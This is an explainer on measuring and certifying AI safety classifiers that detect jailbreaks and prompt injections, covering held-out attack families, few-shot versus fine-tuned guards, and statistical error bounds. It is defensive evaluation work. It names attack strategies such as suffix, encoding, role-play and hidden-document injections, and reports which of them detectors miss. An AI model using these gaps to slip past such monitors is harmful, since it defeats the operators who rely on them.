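Attacks from one family often resemble each other, so their scores can cluster and a classifier can catch or miss the whole family at once. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal states on twelve attack families. For one family, which adds a suffix to a harmful request, a detector running on Llama 2 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.942 but caught only 11% of attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A small change to the threshold, or to the few-shot examples, which shift the scores, could have a similar effect on a prompted classifier.

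### Taking the examples from one family at a time

To find out which families a set of labelled examples helps with, an operator can take the examples from one family and test on all the others:

1. Sort the attacks into families by strategy, such as encoding, role-play and instructions hidden in documents.
2. Set aside a few attacks from each family to use as examples. The attacks left for testing should ask for different harmful things, because otherwise the classifier might recognise the request and not the strategy.
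3. Write one prompt per family, pairing each attack with a safe input in the same form, such as an encoded recipe.
4. Refit the threshold for each prompt so that all prompts have the same FPR on ordinary traffic.
5. Measure the FNR on each family separately, then the FPR on fresh ordinary traffic and on hard negatives.

The results below are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Source of examples | FNR, encoding | FNR, role-play | FNR, hidden instructions | FPR, ordinary traffic | FPR, hard negatives |
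|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40% | 30% | 60% | 1% | 12% |
| Encoding | 5% | 33% | 62% | 1% | 13% |
| Role-play | 41% | 10% | 58% | 1% | 27% |
| Hidden instructions | 44% | 36% | 20% | 1% | 15% |

With the encoding examples, the average FNR falls from 43% to 33%, but the classifier becomes slightly worse at catching the other two families. The role-play examples more than double the false alarms on hard negatives, perhaps because the classifier now flags more harmless fiction. The FPR on ordinary traffic doesn't show this increase because such requests are rare there. Without step 4, examples that merely raised every score would lower the FNR in every column, and the operator might mistake this for learning that carries over between families.

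In leave-one-family-out testing, the prompt contains examples from every attack family except one, and the operator measures the FNR on the missing family. This is closer to what happens when a new kind of attack appears, but using examples from one family at a time shows more clearly what each set of examples contributes.

Either test needs many model calls. Six families with three sets of examples each, plus one zero-shot prompt, make 19 prompts to compare. Running each prompt on 600 attacks, 300 hard negatives and 4,000 ordinary requests (half for fitting the threshold and half for testing it) would take 93,100 calls in total.

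The family with the highest measured false-negative rate (FNR) will usually have a lower true rate. If a classifier missed 20% of the attacks in each of twelve families, and the operator tested 50 attacks per family, the highest measured FNR would typically be about 29% by chance. Testing new attacks from that family would show how much of its difference from the other families is real.

### How examples of one attack can weaken detection of others

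No published experiment seems to apply this full design to a prompted classifier. The closest evidence comes from Tehabsim and colleagues, who changed the reference prompts of a detector called MTK. MTK compares a language model's internal response to an input with its responses to 800 safe and 800 unsafe reference prompts. Like labelled examples in a prompt, the references affect the scores without changing the model's weights.

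The researchers replaced 200 unsafe references with prompts in the style of the suffix attacks, then refitted the threshold for an FPR of 5%. The table shows the share of attacks that MTK caught before and after, averaged over three sets of references.

| Language model | Suffix family, before | Suffix family, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
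| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3, the new references raised average detection across all twelve families from 72.0% to 75.0%, even though detection fell by almost six points on average for the eleven families they were not meant to help. On Mistral, they made detection worse for the family they were meant to help and much worse for the rest.

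As a control, the researchers used 200 ordinary unsafe prompts instead of the suffix-style references. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, this hardly changed detection of the other families, so the losses on those two models seem to come from the suffix-style references. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell to 55.5% in the control too, so that loss may come from replacing references with any new prompts.

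The trade-off might be smaller or absent in a prompted classifier with eight examples, which works differently from a detector with 1,600 references. Still, an operator who adds examples after an attack should rerun the tests for every attack family, including those the classifier used to catch.

### Holding out whole datasets

Holding out a family does not help much if the classifier can tell attacks from safe inputs by their source. Attack benchmarks often have a recognisable format, and the safe inputs may come from a different source. Fomin (2026) studied this problem in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 public datasets, several of which contain only attacks or only safe inputs. A classifier trained to name the source of each text was right 96.6% of the time.

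Fomin trained activation probes to separate attacks from safe inputs and compared two ways of testing them. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test data come from the same datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe trains on all datasets except one and is tested on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

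The effect of training the probe on items from the same dataset varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on a collection of password-extraction attempts was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other items from that collection and 79.4% when it had not. On another dataset, the difference was only 1.2 percentage points. Detection rates also varied with the language model. For one set of attacks on AI agents, the rate was 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and 0% with the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

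Fomin also looked for dataset shortcuts, features that help the probe only when particular datasets are in the training data. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the probe, 14 were shortcuts. Removing them changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the drop. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources also did not close the gap.

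By contrast, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that in leave-one-family-out testing, its trained detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from four held-out families, with no false positives. All four families try to extract an AI system's hidden instructions, so the attacks in each held-out family may have resembled those in the three used for training. The safe prompts for training and testing also came from a single pool, so any shortcut the detector learned for recognising them would have worked on the test prompts too.

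Holding out a dataset shows how the classifier handles a new source, although other datasets may contain the same kind of attack. Holding out an attack family shows how it handles a new strategy, possibly in a familiar format. An operator with enough data should hold out both at once.

A classifier can also learn shortcuts from labelled examples, as may have happened with the photo captions in Class-RAG's library. Safe and unsafe examples should therefore come from the same source where possible.

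### Three kinds of detector on indirect attacks

Fomin also tested three detectors that operators can use without access to a model's internal states: Llama Guard, Llama 3.1 8B with a zero-shot prompt, and Prompt Guard 2, a small fine-tuned classifier from Meta. The table shows how many attacks of each type they caught.

| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Prompted Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
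| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Attacks through an agent's tools | not tested | not tested | 21.5% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| FPR on safe inputs | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

All three detectors caught only between 7% and 37% of the indirect injections, which are hidden in material such as emails. Llama Guard would score very well on a test made up of harmful requests but poorly on one made up of indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard could not be tested on attacks through tools because their input format has no place for tool descriptions.

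The prompted classifier's results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Across four prompts, it caught from 11% of indirect injections, with an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, with an FPR of 18.9%. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught the 93% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so it seems to have treated almost any email as suspicious. With the best prompt that Fomin considered usable, it caught 46.0% at an FPR of 3.5%, compared with 68.2% for the activation probe. It is unknown how much labelled examples would have narrowed this gap.

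### Measuring false positives on several kinds of safe input

The FPR also varies between sources. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real user requests from ToxicChat, MTK's FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Thresholds fitted on real traffic transferred better to other real traffic, but not perfectly.

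Document length can matter even more. DataSentinel, a fine-tuned detector in the comparison by Zou and colleagues, flagged at most 1% of the clean texts in each of four short-text datasets but every clean document in two datasets of long texts, so its average FPR of 33.6% is far from its rate on either kind. If a product handles both chat messages and long reports, its operator should measure the FPR on each.

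*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes ordinary chat from the structured requests that applications send to a model. It counts ordinary chat as free of prompt injections because users have little reason to attack themselves. Chat makes up so much of a model provider's traffic that a detector covering all of that traffic needs a very low FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the fine-tuned PromptShield detector caught 65.3% of injections, while an earlier version of Prompt Guard caught 9.4%.

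Hard negatives need a separate test because ordinary traffic contains few of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes earlier work in which harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore" or "system" caused detectors to fail. In the paper's own tests, the best detector changed with the type of data. Fine-tuned transformer models did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simpler model based on words was surprisingly competitive on hard negatives. An operator who compares classifiers only on ordinary traffic could therefore choose one that does badly on hard negatives.

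Neither PromptShield nor the detectors that Akinrele and Gowda compared learn from labelled examples in a prompt. Their results show how to measure the false-positive rate, but not whether few-shot prompting would lower it.

### Rapid Response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of few-shot prompting across attack families. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, observed that attackers often break new defences within hours. They proposed that developers watch for new attacks and adapt their defences after seeing only a few examples.

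They used Llama Guard 2 to filter the inputs of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The attacks came from six families:

- repeated rewriting of a request by another model
- placing a request inside a different task
- asking the model to change its rules
- filling the prompt with invented exchanges
- gradual escalation over a conversation
- encoding

Each family also had an unseen variant, such as a different code or an additional disguise. Each test set used 100 harmful requests that appeared in no other set.

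The defences used as few as one successful attack from each family. A language model then wrote about 1,000 harmful requests per family that imitated these attacks. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material. The table gives their results for one observed attack per family, or the general pattern where they report no figure.

| Defence | Method | Attacks like those observed | Unseen variants |
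|---|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Trains Llama Guard 2 on attacks and harmless requests | Success rate fell by 99.6% | Success rate fell by 93.6% |
| Guard Few-shot | Puts the five most similar attacks in Llama Guard 2's prompt | Smaller fall than with fine-tuning | Lost less of its effect than Regex or Embedding |
| Regex | Blocks text patterns written by a language model | Success rate fell more than 15-fold | Lost much of its effect |
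| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on text vectors | Smaller fall than with fine-tuning | Lost much of its effect |
| Defense Prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's request | Smaller fall than with fine-tuning | Sometimes did better than on observed attacks |

All five defences increased refusals on harmless requests from WildChat. Peng and colleagues call the increases acceptable, and Guard Fine-tuning's increase minimal. They give the refusal rates and the results for each attack family and language model only in plots, so the text has no refusal rates to compare with the 99.6% and 93.6%, and no figures for Guard Few-shot on each family.

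The researchers also probably did not compare fine-tuning and few-shot prompting at the same FPR, which is a more serious problem. After fine-tuning, they refitted the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, but they describe no such step for Guard Few-shot.

Guard Few-shot seems to have shown Llama Guard 2 only unsafe examples. The paper says that all methods used harmless WildChat requests, but its detailed description of this method mentions only attacks. If Llama Guard 2 is biased toward the majority label among its examples, seeing only unsafe ones would make it flag more requests, both harmful and harmless. Guard Few-shot might therefore do worse at an equal false-positive rate than the published results suggest, and it might do better with some safe examples in the prompt.

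### What the attack success rate measures

The attack success rate in *Rapid Response* is not the filter's FNR. An attack succeeds only if the filter passes it and the main model then gives a harmful answer:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{FNR} \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{passed})$$

If the filter misses 40% of attacks and the main model gives a harmful answer to a quarter of those, the attack success rate is 10%. If the operator later replaced the main model with one that is easier to manipulate, more attacks would succeed even if the filter stayed the same. The refusal rate likewise includes refusals by both the filter and the main model.

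The choice of attacks also affects the results. Llama Guard 2 blocked the standard version of one attack every time, so Peng and colleagues modified the attack until it got through. This makes sense in a study of how to respond to successful attacks, but the success rates before adaptation are not estimates of how often the filter would fail on ordinary attacks.

The unseen variants test whether a defence can handle changes to a strategy it was given examples of. Every defence had at least one example from each of the six families, so the experiment does not show how well a defence would handle a seventh. An operator could find out by removing one family from both the observed attacks and the imitations, then testing on that family.

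The refusal test was probably easy as well. The WildChat requests had passed through filters for inappropriate content, and the researchers used harmless WildChat requests to train the fine-tuned guard. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have adapted the guard to this kind of request. Harmless role-play or encoded text would be a harder test, because it looks more like the attacks in the training data.

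The good results from a few examples depended on many generated imitations. The average attack success rate against Guard Fine-tuning, across the observed attacks and their variants, fell from 12% without imitations to about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per family.

### Retraining a guard model after each new threat

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar production system, which the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies uses to update a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. When the guard model fails on a new form of attack or a new category of harm, staff confirm the problem and collect at least 30 examples. Larger language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half of them safe.

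Many of the safe texts are hard negatives. For a new category, such as help with gambling, all the safe texts are on the same topic as the harmful ones but ask for something legitimate, such as advice on avoiding gambling. For a new form of attack, 20% to 30% of the safe texts are hard negatives, and the rest are ordinary safe requests rewritten in the new form. This is meant to teach the guard model that the form alone is not unsafe.

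The researchers report both error rates for two of the six threats they studied:

| Threat | Guard model | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 17.8% | 57.4% |
| Help with gambling | Retrained | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Role-play | Original | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| Role-play | Retrained | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The original model caught 97.4% of the role-play attacks but also flagged two-thirds of the safe role-play requests. Measuring only the FNR would have missed these false positives, and the model's F1 of 84% gave little indication of them. Operators testing a new attack family therefore also need safe inputs in the same form.

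Ming and colleagues credit the hard negatives with keeping false positives low, but their main experiments did not test the system without them. They did test the effect of easy texts by training the gambling version only on texts that the old model had misclassified or classified with low confidence. That version had an FPR of 8.8% and an FNR of 10.1%. Adding back some easy texts produced the much lower error rates in the table.

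Training successive versions of the model on one threat also did little to help with others. The original model had an F1 of 58% on a threat that disguises harmful requests with mathematical symbols. Five rounds of training on other threats raised this only to 69%, but after a round on the threat itself, F1 was 97%. The final model also scored between 92% and 97% on three sets of attacks reproduced from published research, so it had learned more than the details of Sangfor's own traffic.

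Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help from staff. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write its training texts are weak in such languages. These are a company's results for its own product, but the researchers released their test sets, so others can test different classifiers on them.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

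Adding examples to a prompt is faster than retraining. An operator can add them in minutes, and most of the delay then comes from testing the new prompt across attack families. Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours per update, including about two hours of staff time and at least six hours of training on eight high-end processors. The company's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

Fine-tuning takes more resources at the start than adding examples to the prompt, but it doesn't lengthen each request. Five examples of 300 tokens each would add 1.5 billion tokens per million requests. Long attacks are also a problem because Llama Guard 2 can process only 8,192 tokens at a time. Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of any prompt that exceeded this limit. Five long attacks used as examples could fill most of that space and leave the filter with only part of the text to judge.

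Showing the model examples of attacks that resemble the request may also cause false positives. The defence in *GuardrailAgent*, which compares requests with stored material, had a false-positive rate of 1.6%, against 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The paper attributes most of the defence's remaining false positives to overly cautious matching.

Fine-tuning has better published results than few-shot prompting on transfer to new variants, but those results come from 2024 models and were probably measured at unequal false-positive rates. A fair comparison would use the same guard model and attacks, give the few-shot prompt both safe and unsafe examples, and fit both thresholds to the same false-positive rate. Nobody seems to have published one. For entirely new attack families, Ming and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on other threats helps only a little, and few-shot prompting may do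 no better.

Both methods therefore depend on someone noticing the new attack. AdaptiveGuard, an automatic system that Ming and colleagues used for comparison, adapts when it detects unusual inputs. It never adapted to two new categories of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary. Since new threats can look ordinary, operators also need to review samples of the traffic that the classifier passed.

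An operator could use labelled examples as a temporary fix while preparing data for fine-tuning, then remove them once the new guard model is ready. Each change needs its own test. Sangfor releases an update only if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. Separate FPR and FNR limits for each attack family would be safer.

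## Bounding the error rates of the chosen prompt

An operator who has chosen a prompt and a threshold still knows the error rates only from a sample. If the classifier misses none of 20 test attacks, its true FNR could still be 10%, since a classifier with that rate would catch all 20 about one time in eight. A Clopper-Pearson bound gives the highest error rate that is plausible given the test result. The bound works for any classifier, and Jawad and colleagues have used it to choose prompts for safety classifiers.

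### How many test cases a bound needs

Suppose the classifier misses k of n independent attacks. The upper bound u, at 95% confidence, is the FNR at which k or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With no misses, this reduces to:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 59 attacks and no misses, u is 4.95%. With 58 it is 5.03%, so a 5% bound needs at least 59 attacks without a miss, and a 1% bound needs 299. The same formula applies to the FPR if the operator counts false alarms on safe inputs. An FPR bound of 0.1% needs 2,995 safe inputs without a false alarm. Three divided by the target rate gives the approximate number of inputs needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same figures for tests that count an AI model's harmful outputs.

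Each error raises the number of cases needed:

| Errors in the test | Cases for a 5% bound | Cases for a 1% bound | Cases for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |

The few-shot prompt in the earlier worked case missed 25 of 200 attacks, so its measured FNR is 12.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 17%. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of labelled cases needed. At 90% confidence, 45 cases without an error are enough for a 5% bound, according to *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026).

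These are minimum numbers, and a classifier that meets the target will often fail the test. If the true FPR is 0.05%, half the limit, the classifier has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 2,995 safe inputs. For an 80% chance of showing that the FPR is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 19,400 safe inputs and can allow up to 12 false alarms.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the availability of a certificate as the chance of showing that an error rate is below a limit. It shows that this chance falls quickly as the true rate nears the limit. An operator needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of showing that an error rate of 5% is below 10%. Bounding the rate for each of fifty groups at once takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true rate is 9%. It is usually easier to choose a prompt well inside the limit than to collect enough data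 to prove that a borderline one passes.

All these figures assume independent cases. Kaur uses a standard correction for test sets built from templates. If the cases come in clusters of average size m, and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the effective number of cases is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With clusters of 25 rewordings and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 300 attacks give about as much information as 88 independent ones. If the classifier missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be roughly 3.3% rather than 1%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the clusters statistically where they matter. Running the same attack through the classifier five times adds even less information, because it is still one attack.

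### Reporting the best of many example sets

Suppose an operator tests 20 sets of labelled examples on the same 200 attacks, and every set has a true FNR of 10%. If the sets' misses were independent, the best set would typically miss about 12 attacks, or 6%. An operator who ignored the other 19 sets would calculate an upper bound of 9.5%, which is below the true rate. In practice the sets would miss many of the same attacks, which reduces the distortion by an amount that depends on the classifier.

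The same effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, makes the best of many example orders look better than it is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the effect arises even though a prompted model does not learn from the test data.

Measurements on other tasks suggest that the effect can be as large as the improvements operators hope for. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated how much better the best candidate would appear than the starting prompt if no candidate were actually better. With 20 candidates and 50 mathematics problems, the best would typically appear 6.2 percentage points better, and in one case out of twenty at least 9.8 points better. With three candidates and 100 problems, the typical apparent gain was 1.9 points. But one prompt chosen that way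 scored 6.0 points higher on the selection data and kept 4.4 points of that gain on new problems.

A small selection set also leads to worse prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested MIPROv2, a program that searches for instructions and labelled examples together, on sorting questions by type. When MIPROv2 selected on 16 items, the prompt it returned gained 5.8 points on held-out data, and the selection score overstated the gain by 5.5 points. With a larger selection set, the held-out gain was 11.4 points, and the selection score overstated it by 0.7. In some runs on 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

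The operator can avoid this problem by testing only the winner on fresh attacks. If the winner catches 59 out of 59, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, however many sets the operator compared beforehand. If the winner fails, the operator can't test the runner-up on the same 59 attacks without accounting for the first test.

### The Bonferroni correction

If 20 prompts each have a true FNR of 5%, each has a 4.8% chance of missing none of 59 attacks. With independent misses, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

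$$1 - (1 - 0.95^{59})^{20} \approx 63\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of prompts. For 20 prompts and 95% confidence overall, each prompt must pass at a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With no misses, the number of attacks needed for a 5% bound is:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.95} = 116.8$$

The test needs 117 attacks, and the operator may then use any prompt that misses none of them. A 1% bound needs 597 attacks. In the example with 200 attacks, the corrected bound for the set that missed 12 is 12.3%, which no longer excludes the true rate of 10%. The correction is valid whether or not the prompts tend to miss the same attacks.

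The number of attacks needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of prompts tested. Twenty example sets in 20 orders each make 400 prompts, for which 176 attacks are enough. But the operator has to count every prompt tested on those attacks, including the discarded ones.

Priye and colleagues avoid dividing the error among tests by using fixed-sequence testing, in which the order of the tests is set in advance and testing stops at the first failure. An operator could rank the prompts on development data, test the most promising first at the full 5% level, and go on to the next only after a pass. The method also suits a classifier that outputs scores. The operator starts from a low threshold, at which few attacks get through, and raises it step by step until the FNR test fails. The last threshold that passed is safe to use. However, if the first test fails by bad luck, the procedure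 ends without approving any prompt or threshold.

### CPS: a fixed list of prompts

Jawad and colleagues treat the choice of a system prompt as a constrained problem. With p for the prompt and α for the highest FNR the operator will accept, the aim is:

$$\max_p \; \bigl(1 - \text{FPR}(p)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR}(p) \le \alpha$$

The constraint must hold with at least 90% probability over the draw of the test set, because it has to apply to future inputs and not only to the test data. Each dataset is split at random into 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certifying them and 20% for a final check.

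Certified Prompt Search (CPS) works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data. Give each to GEPA, a program in which a language model revises a prompt after feedback on its errors. This produces 20 prompts.
2. Run all 20 on the certification attacks and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound on each FNR. The total permitted error is 10%, so each bound uses a level of 0.10/20 = 0.005.
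3. Keep the prompts whose bound is at or below α.
4. Among these, choose the one that passes the most safe certification inputs. If no prompt is left, return nothing.

The Bonferroni correction is valid here because the list is complete before anyone looks at the certification data. How much the correction lowers the number of misses allowed depends on the number of attacks. A prompt can be certified as having an FNR of at most 10% if it misses no more than 67 of 903 attacks (7.4%) in the largest dataset, but in a smaller one it can miss only 5 of 149 (3.4%).

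### CRISP: new prompts written after each test

CPS can only choose from a list of prompts drawn up in advance. If all 20 prompts miss too many attacks, the operator would naturally look at the failures and write a better one. But the operator cannot treat this new prompt as a 21st candidate on the list, because it depends on earlier test results.

Jawad and colleagues' other method, CRISP, begins with a single starting prompt and runs for up to 20 rounds:

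1. Take the certified prompt that passes the most safe training inputs, and ask a language model to rewrite it so that it stops flagging certain harmless ones.
2. Take the uncertified prompt with the lowest FNR on the training data, and ask for a rewrite that catches certain attacks it missed.
3. Obtain an FNR bound for each new prompt and add both prompts to the pool.
4. At the end, choose the certified prompt that passes the most safe certification inputs. The search never touches these inputs before this step.

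Step 3 uses a reusable holdout, which is test data that a search can use repeatedly because each use reveals very little about the data. CRISP's version, Guess-and-Check, first calculates a bound from the training attacks. If that bound exceeds α, it rejects the prompt without using the certification attacks. Otherwise, it also calculates a bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, Guess-and-Check releases it, revealing only that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a coarsely rounded figure from the certification data, with a safety margin added, and records a failure.

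Each check uses up part of the permitted 10% error, and failures make later checks stricter. The search stops when no useful rounding is left. The possible answers are so few that, before seeing the certification attacks, one could in principle draw a tree of every prompt the search might write. The proof divides the 10% among the branches of that tree, much as a Bonferroni correction divides it among the items on a list.

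### What the two methods achieved

The researchers used four datasets. BIPIA contains injections hidden in otherwise harmless documents. Deepset is a small set of direct injections and jailbreaks. The other two concern replies that reveal a confidential system prompt or someone's private information. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini both classified the injection data, but only gpt-5.4-mini classified the replies.

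The table gives the FNR and then the FPR on the final test data. ProTeGi, like GEPA and MIPROv2, searches for the prompt with the best average accuracy.

| Method | BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini | BIPIA, gpt-5.4-mini | Deepset, gpt-4o-mini | Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% / 10% | 38% / 7% | 29% / 8% | 35% / 3% |
| ProTeGi | 19% / 20% | 15% / 22% | 7% / 5% | 11% / 1% |
| GEPA | 33% / 10% | 40% / 5% | 16% / 5% | 15% / 0% |
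| MIPROv2 | 37% / 12% | 21% / 12% | 29% / 3% | 24% / 1% |
| CPS, FNR limit 20% | 12% / 14% | none certified | 5% / 3% | 9% / 1% |
| CRISP, FNR limit 20% | 11% / 14% | 14% / 15% | 13% / 5% | 5% / 1% |
| CPS, FNR limit 10% | 6% / 16% | none certified | none certified | none certified |
| CRISP, FNR limit 10% | 2% / 42% | 1% / 22% | 2% / 17% | 4% / 6% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. CPS certified nothing in four of its twelve injection settings (the table omits the 30% limit, at which CPS always succeeded), while CRISP found a prompt in all twelve. The causes of the four failures probably differ. On Deepset, a prompt had to miss fewer than 4% of attacks to pass, so the small sample was a large part of the problem. On BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and a 20% limit, a prompt could miss about 16% of attacks and still pass. None of the 20 prompts passed, so GEPA had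 not written a strict enough prompt.

At the 10% FNR limit on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt for gpt-4o-mini missed only 2% of attacks but flagged 42% of safe documents. The CPS prompt met the same limit with an FPR of 16%. CRISP seems to have stopped far below the limit, where lowering the FNR further adds many false positives. When the researchers repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits with a 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 met the limit on test data. Their average FNR was 9%, less than half the limit.

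On the replies, where the limit was 30%, certification added a guarantee but no clear improvement. All three ordinary optimisers also stayed below 30%. On leaked system prompts, CPS had an FNR of 21% and ProTeGi had an FNR of 15%, both with an FPR of 22%. That comparison used only 52 attacks and 40 safe replies.

Neither method bounds the FPR. The paper does prove that the chosen prompt's FPR is unlikely to exceed that of the best certified prompt by more than a certain margin, but with 20 prompts, 897 safe inputs and a 10% chance of error, that margin is almost 12 percentage points. An operator who has promised an FPR below 1% needs a separate test on fresh safe inputs.

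The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of labelled examples. The starting prompts contain none. In CRISP, the model that rewrites a prompt is given up to six labelled cases but is told to return only a short revised prompt. The candidates are therefore essentially zero-shot, although a rewritten prompt could include a copied case. Among the baselines, only MIPROv2 could include examples, up to a maximum of three. Their effect can't be isolated from its results, because MIPROv2 also changes the instructions and optimizes for accuracy instead of a low FNR.

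The CPS proof does not depend on what the prompts contain, so an operator could replace GEPA's 20 prompts with 20 sets of labelled examples. The sets would have to be final before certification, and no example could come from the certification data. If the classifier retrieves its examples, the library and the retrieval rule are part of the prompt, so adding even one text to the library creates a new, uncertified prompt.

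### New attacks void the bound

A Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. In Kaur's formal statement, a test without failures bounds the average failure rate over the test distribution, but it doesn't limit the failure rate in real use without an assumption that connects the two.

Suppose an operator has shown that the FNR is at most 5% on three attack families. A fourth family appears, the classifier misses 90% of it, and it grows to a tenth of all attacks. The overall FNR could then be:

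$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 13.5\%$$

The original calculation was correct, but it no longer applies to the current traffic. Jawad and colleagues note that a change in the users or the underlying model can invalidate a certificate in the same way.

Bounding the FNR separately for each attack family protects against a change in the mix of known families, but not against new families. To bound the FNR at 5% in each of five families, with 95% confidence in all five bounds together, the operator needs to test 90 attacks from each family and find no misses. Results on held-out families can indicate how high the FNR might be on a new family, but they don't guarantee a limit.

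The bound covers a single attempt, so it also doesn't apply to attackers who keep trying. Jawad and colleagues let a simulated attacker send up to 100 variants of each of 30 injections to gpt-4o-mini. With MIPROv2's prompt, at least one variant got through for 80% of the injections within 40 attempts. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit, this happened for no more than 7% of the injections, even after 100 attempts. But this is the same CRISP prompt that flagged 42% of safe documents, and a fair comparison would need prompts with equal FPRs.

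### Errors in the test labels

The bounds also treat every test label as correct. *GLiGuard* disputes, for example, the label "safe" on a request to find a hit man and on a question about how much of something is a fatal dose. It also disputes the label "unsafe" on a question about how to "wipe out the competition" and on a request for the driving licence number of the fictional Frodo Baggins. Some of the disputed texts, such as "Are you doing well today?", were single lines cut from longer conversations, so readers could not tell from the line alone why it was unsafe. *GLiGuard* gives no percentages, so it is unclear how common the problem is in these benchmarks.

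Even a few such labels can overwhelm a low FPR. Take 10,000 inputs labelled safe, of which 2%, or 200, are really attacks. The measured FPR mixes false alarms with correct detections:

$$\text{measured FPR} = 0.98 \times \text{FPR} + 0.02 \times (1 - \text{FNR})$$

| Safe inputs flagged, of 9,800 | Mislabelled attacks flagged, of 200 | Measured FPR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 180 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
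| 0 | 200 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.02% |

If 2% of the examples labelled benign are actually attacks, a perfect classifier would have a measured FPR of 2%. A classifier with a true FPR of 1% that catches 90% of attacks would have a measured FPR of 2.8%. To get a measured FPR of 1%, a classifier has to miss at least half of the mislabelled attacks. An operator who picks the prompt with the lowest measured FPR may therefore be picking the one that misses the most attacks.

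Testing for a bound of 0.1% requires almost perfect labels. Suppose the operator takes 2,995 requests from real traffic and assumes that all are safe, when 0.1% are harmful. A classifier that never raises a false alarm and catches 90% of attacks would have only a 7% chance of flagging none of them. In the other 93% of tests, at least one correct detection would be counted as a false alarm, and the test would not support the bound.

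Harmless inputs mislabelled as unsafe have a similar effect on the FNR. If 2% of the inputs labelled unsafe are harmless, a set of 59 has a 70% chance of containing at least one. A perfect classifier would mark that input safe, which would count as a false negative, so it would fail the test for a 5% bound.

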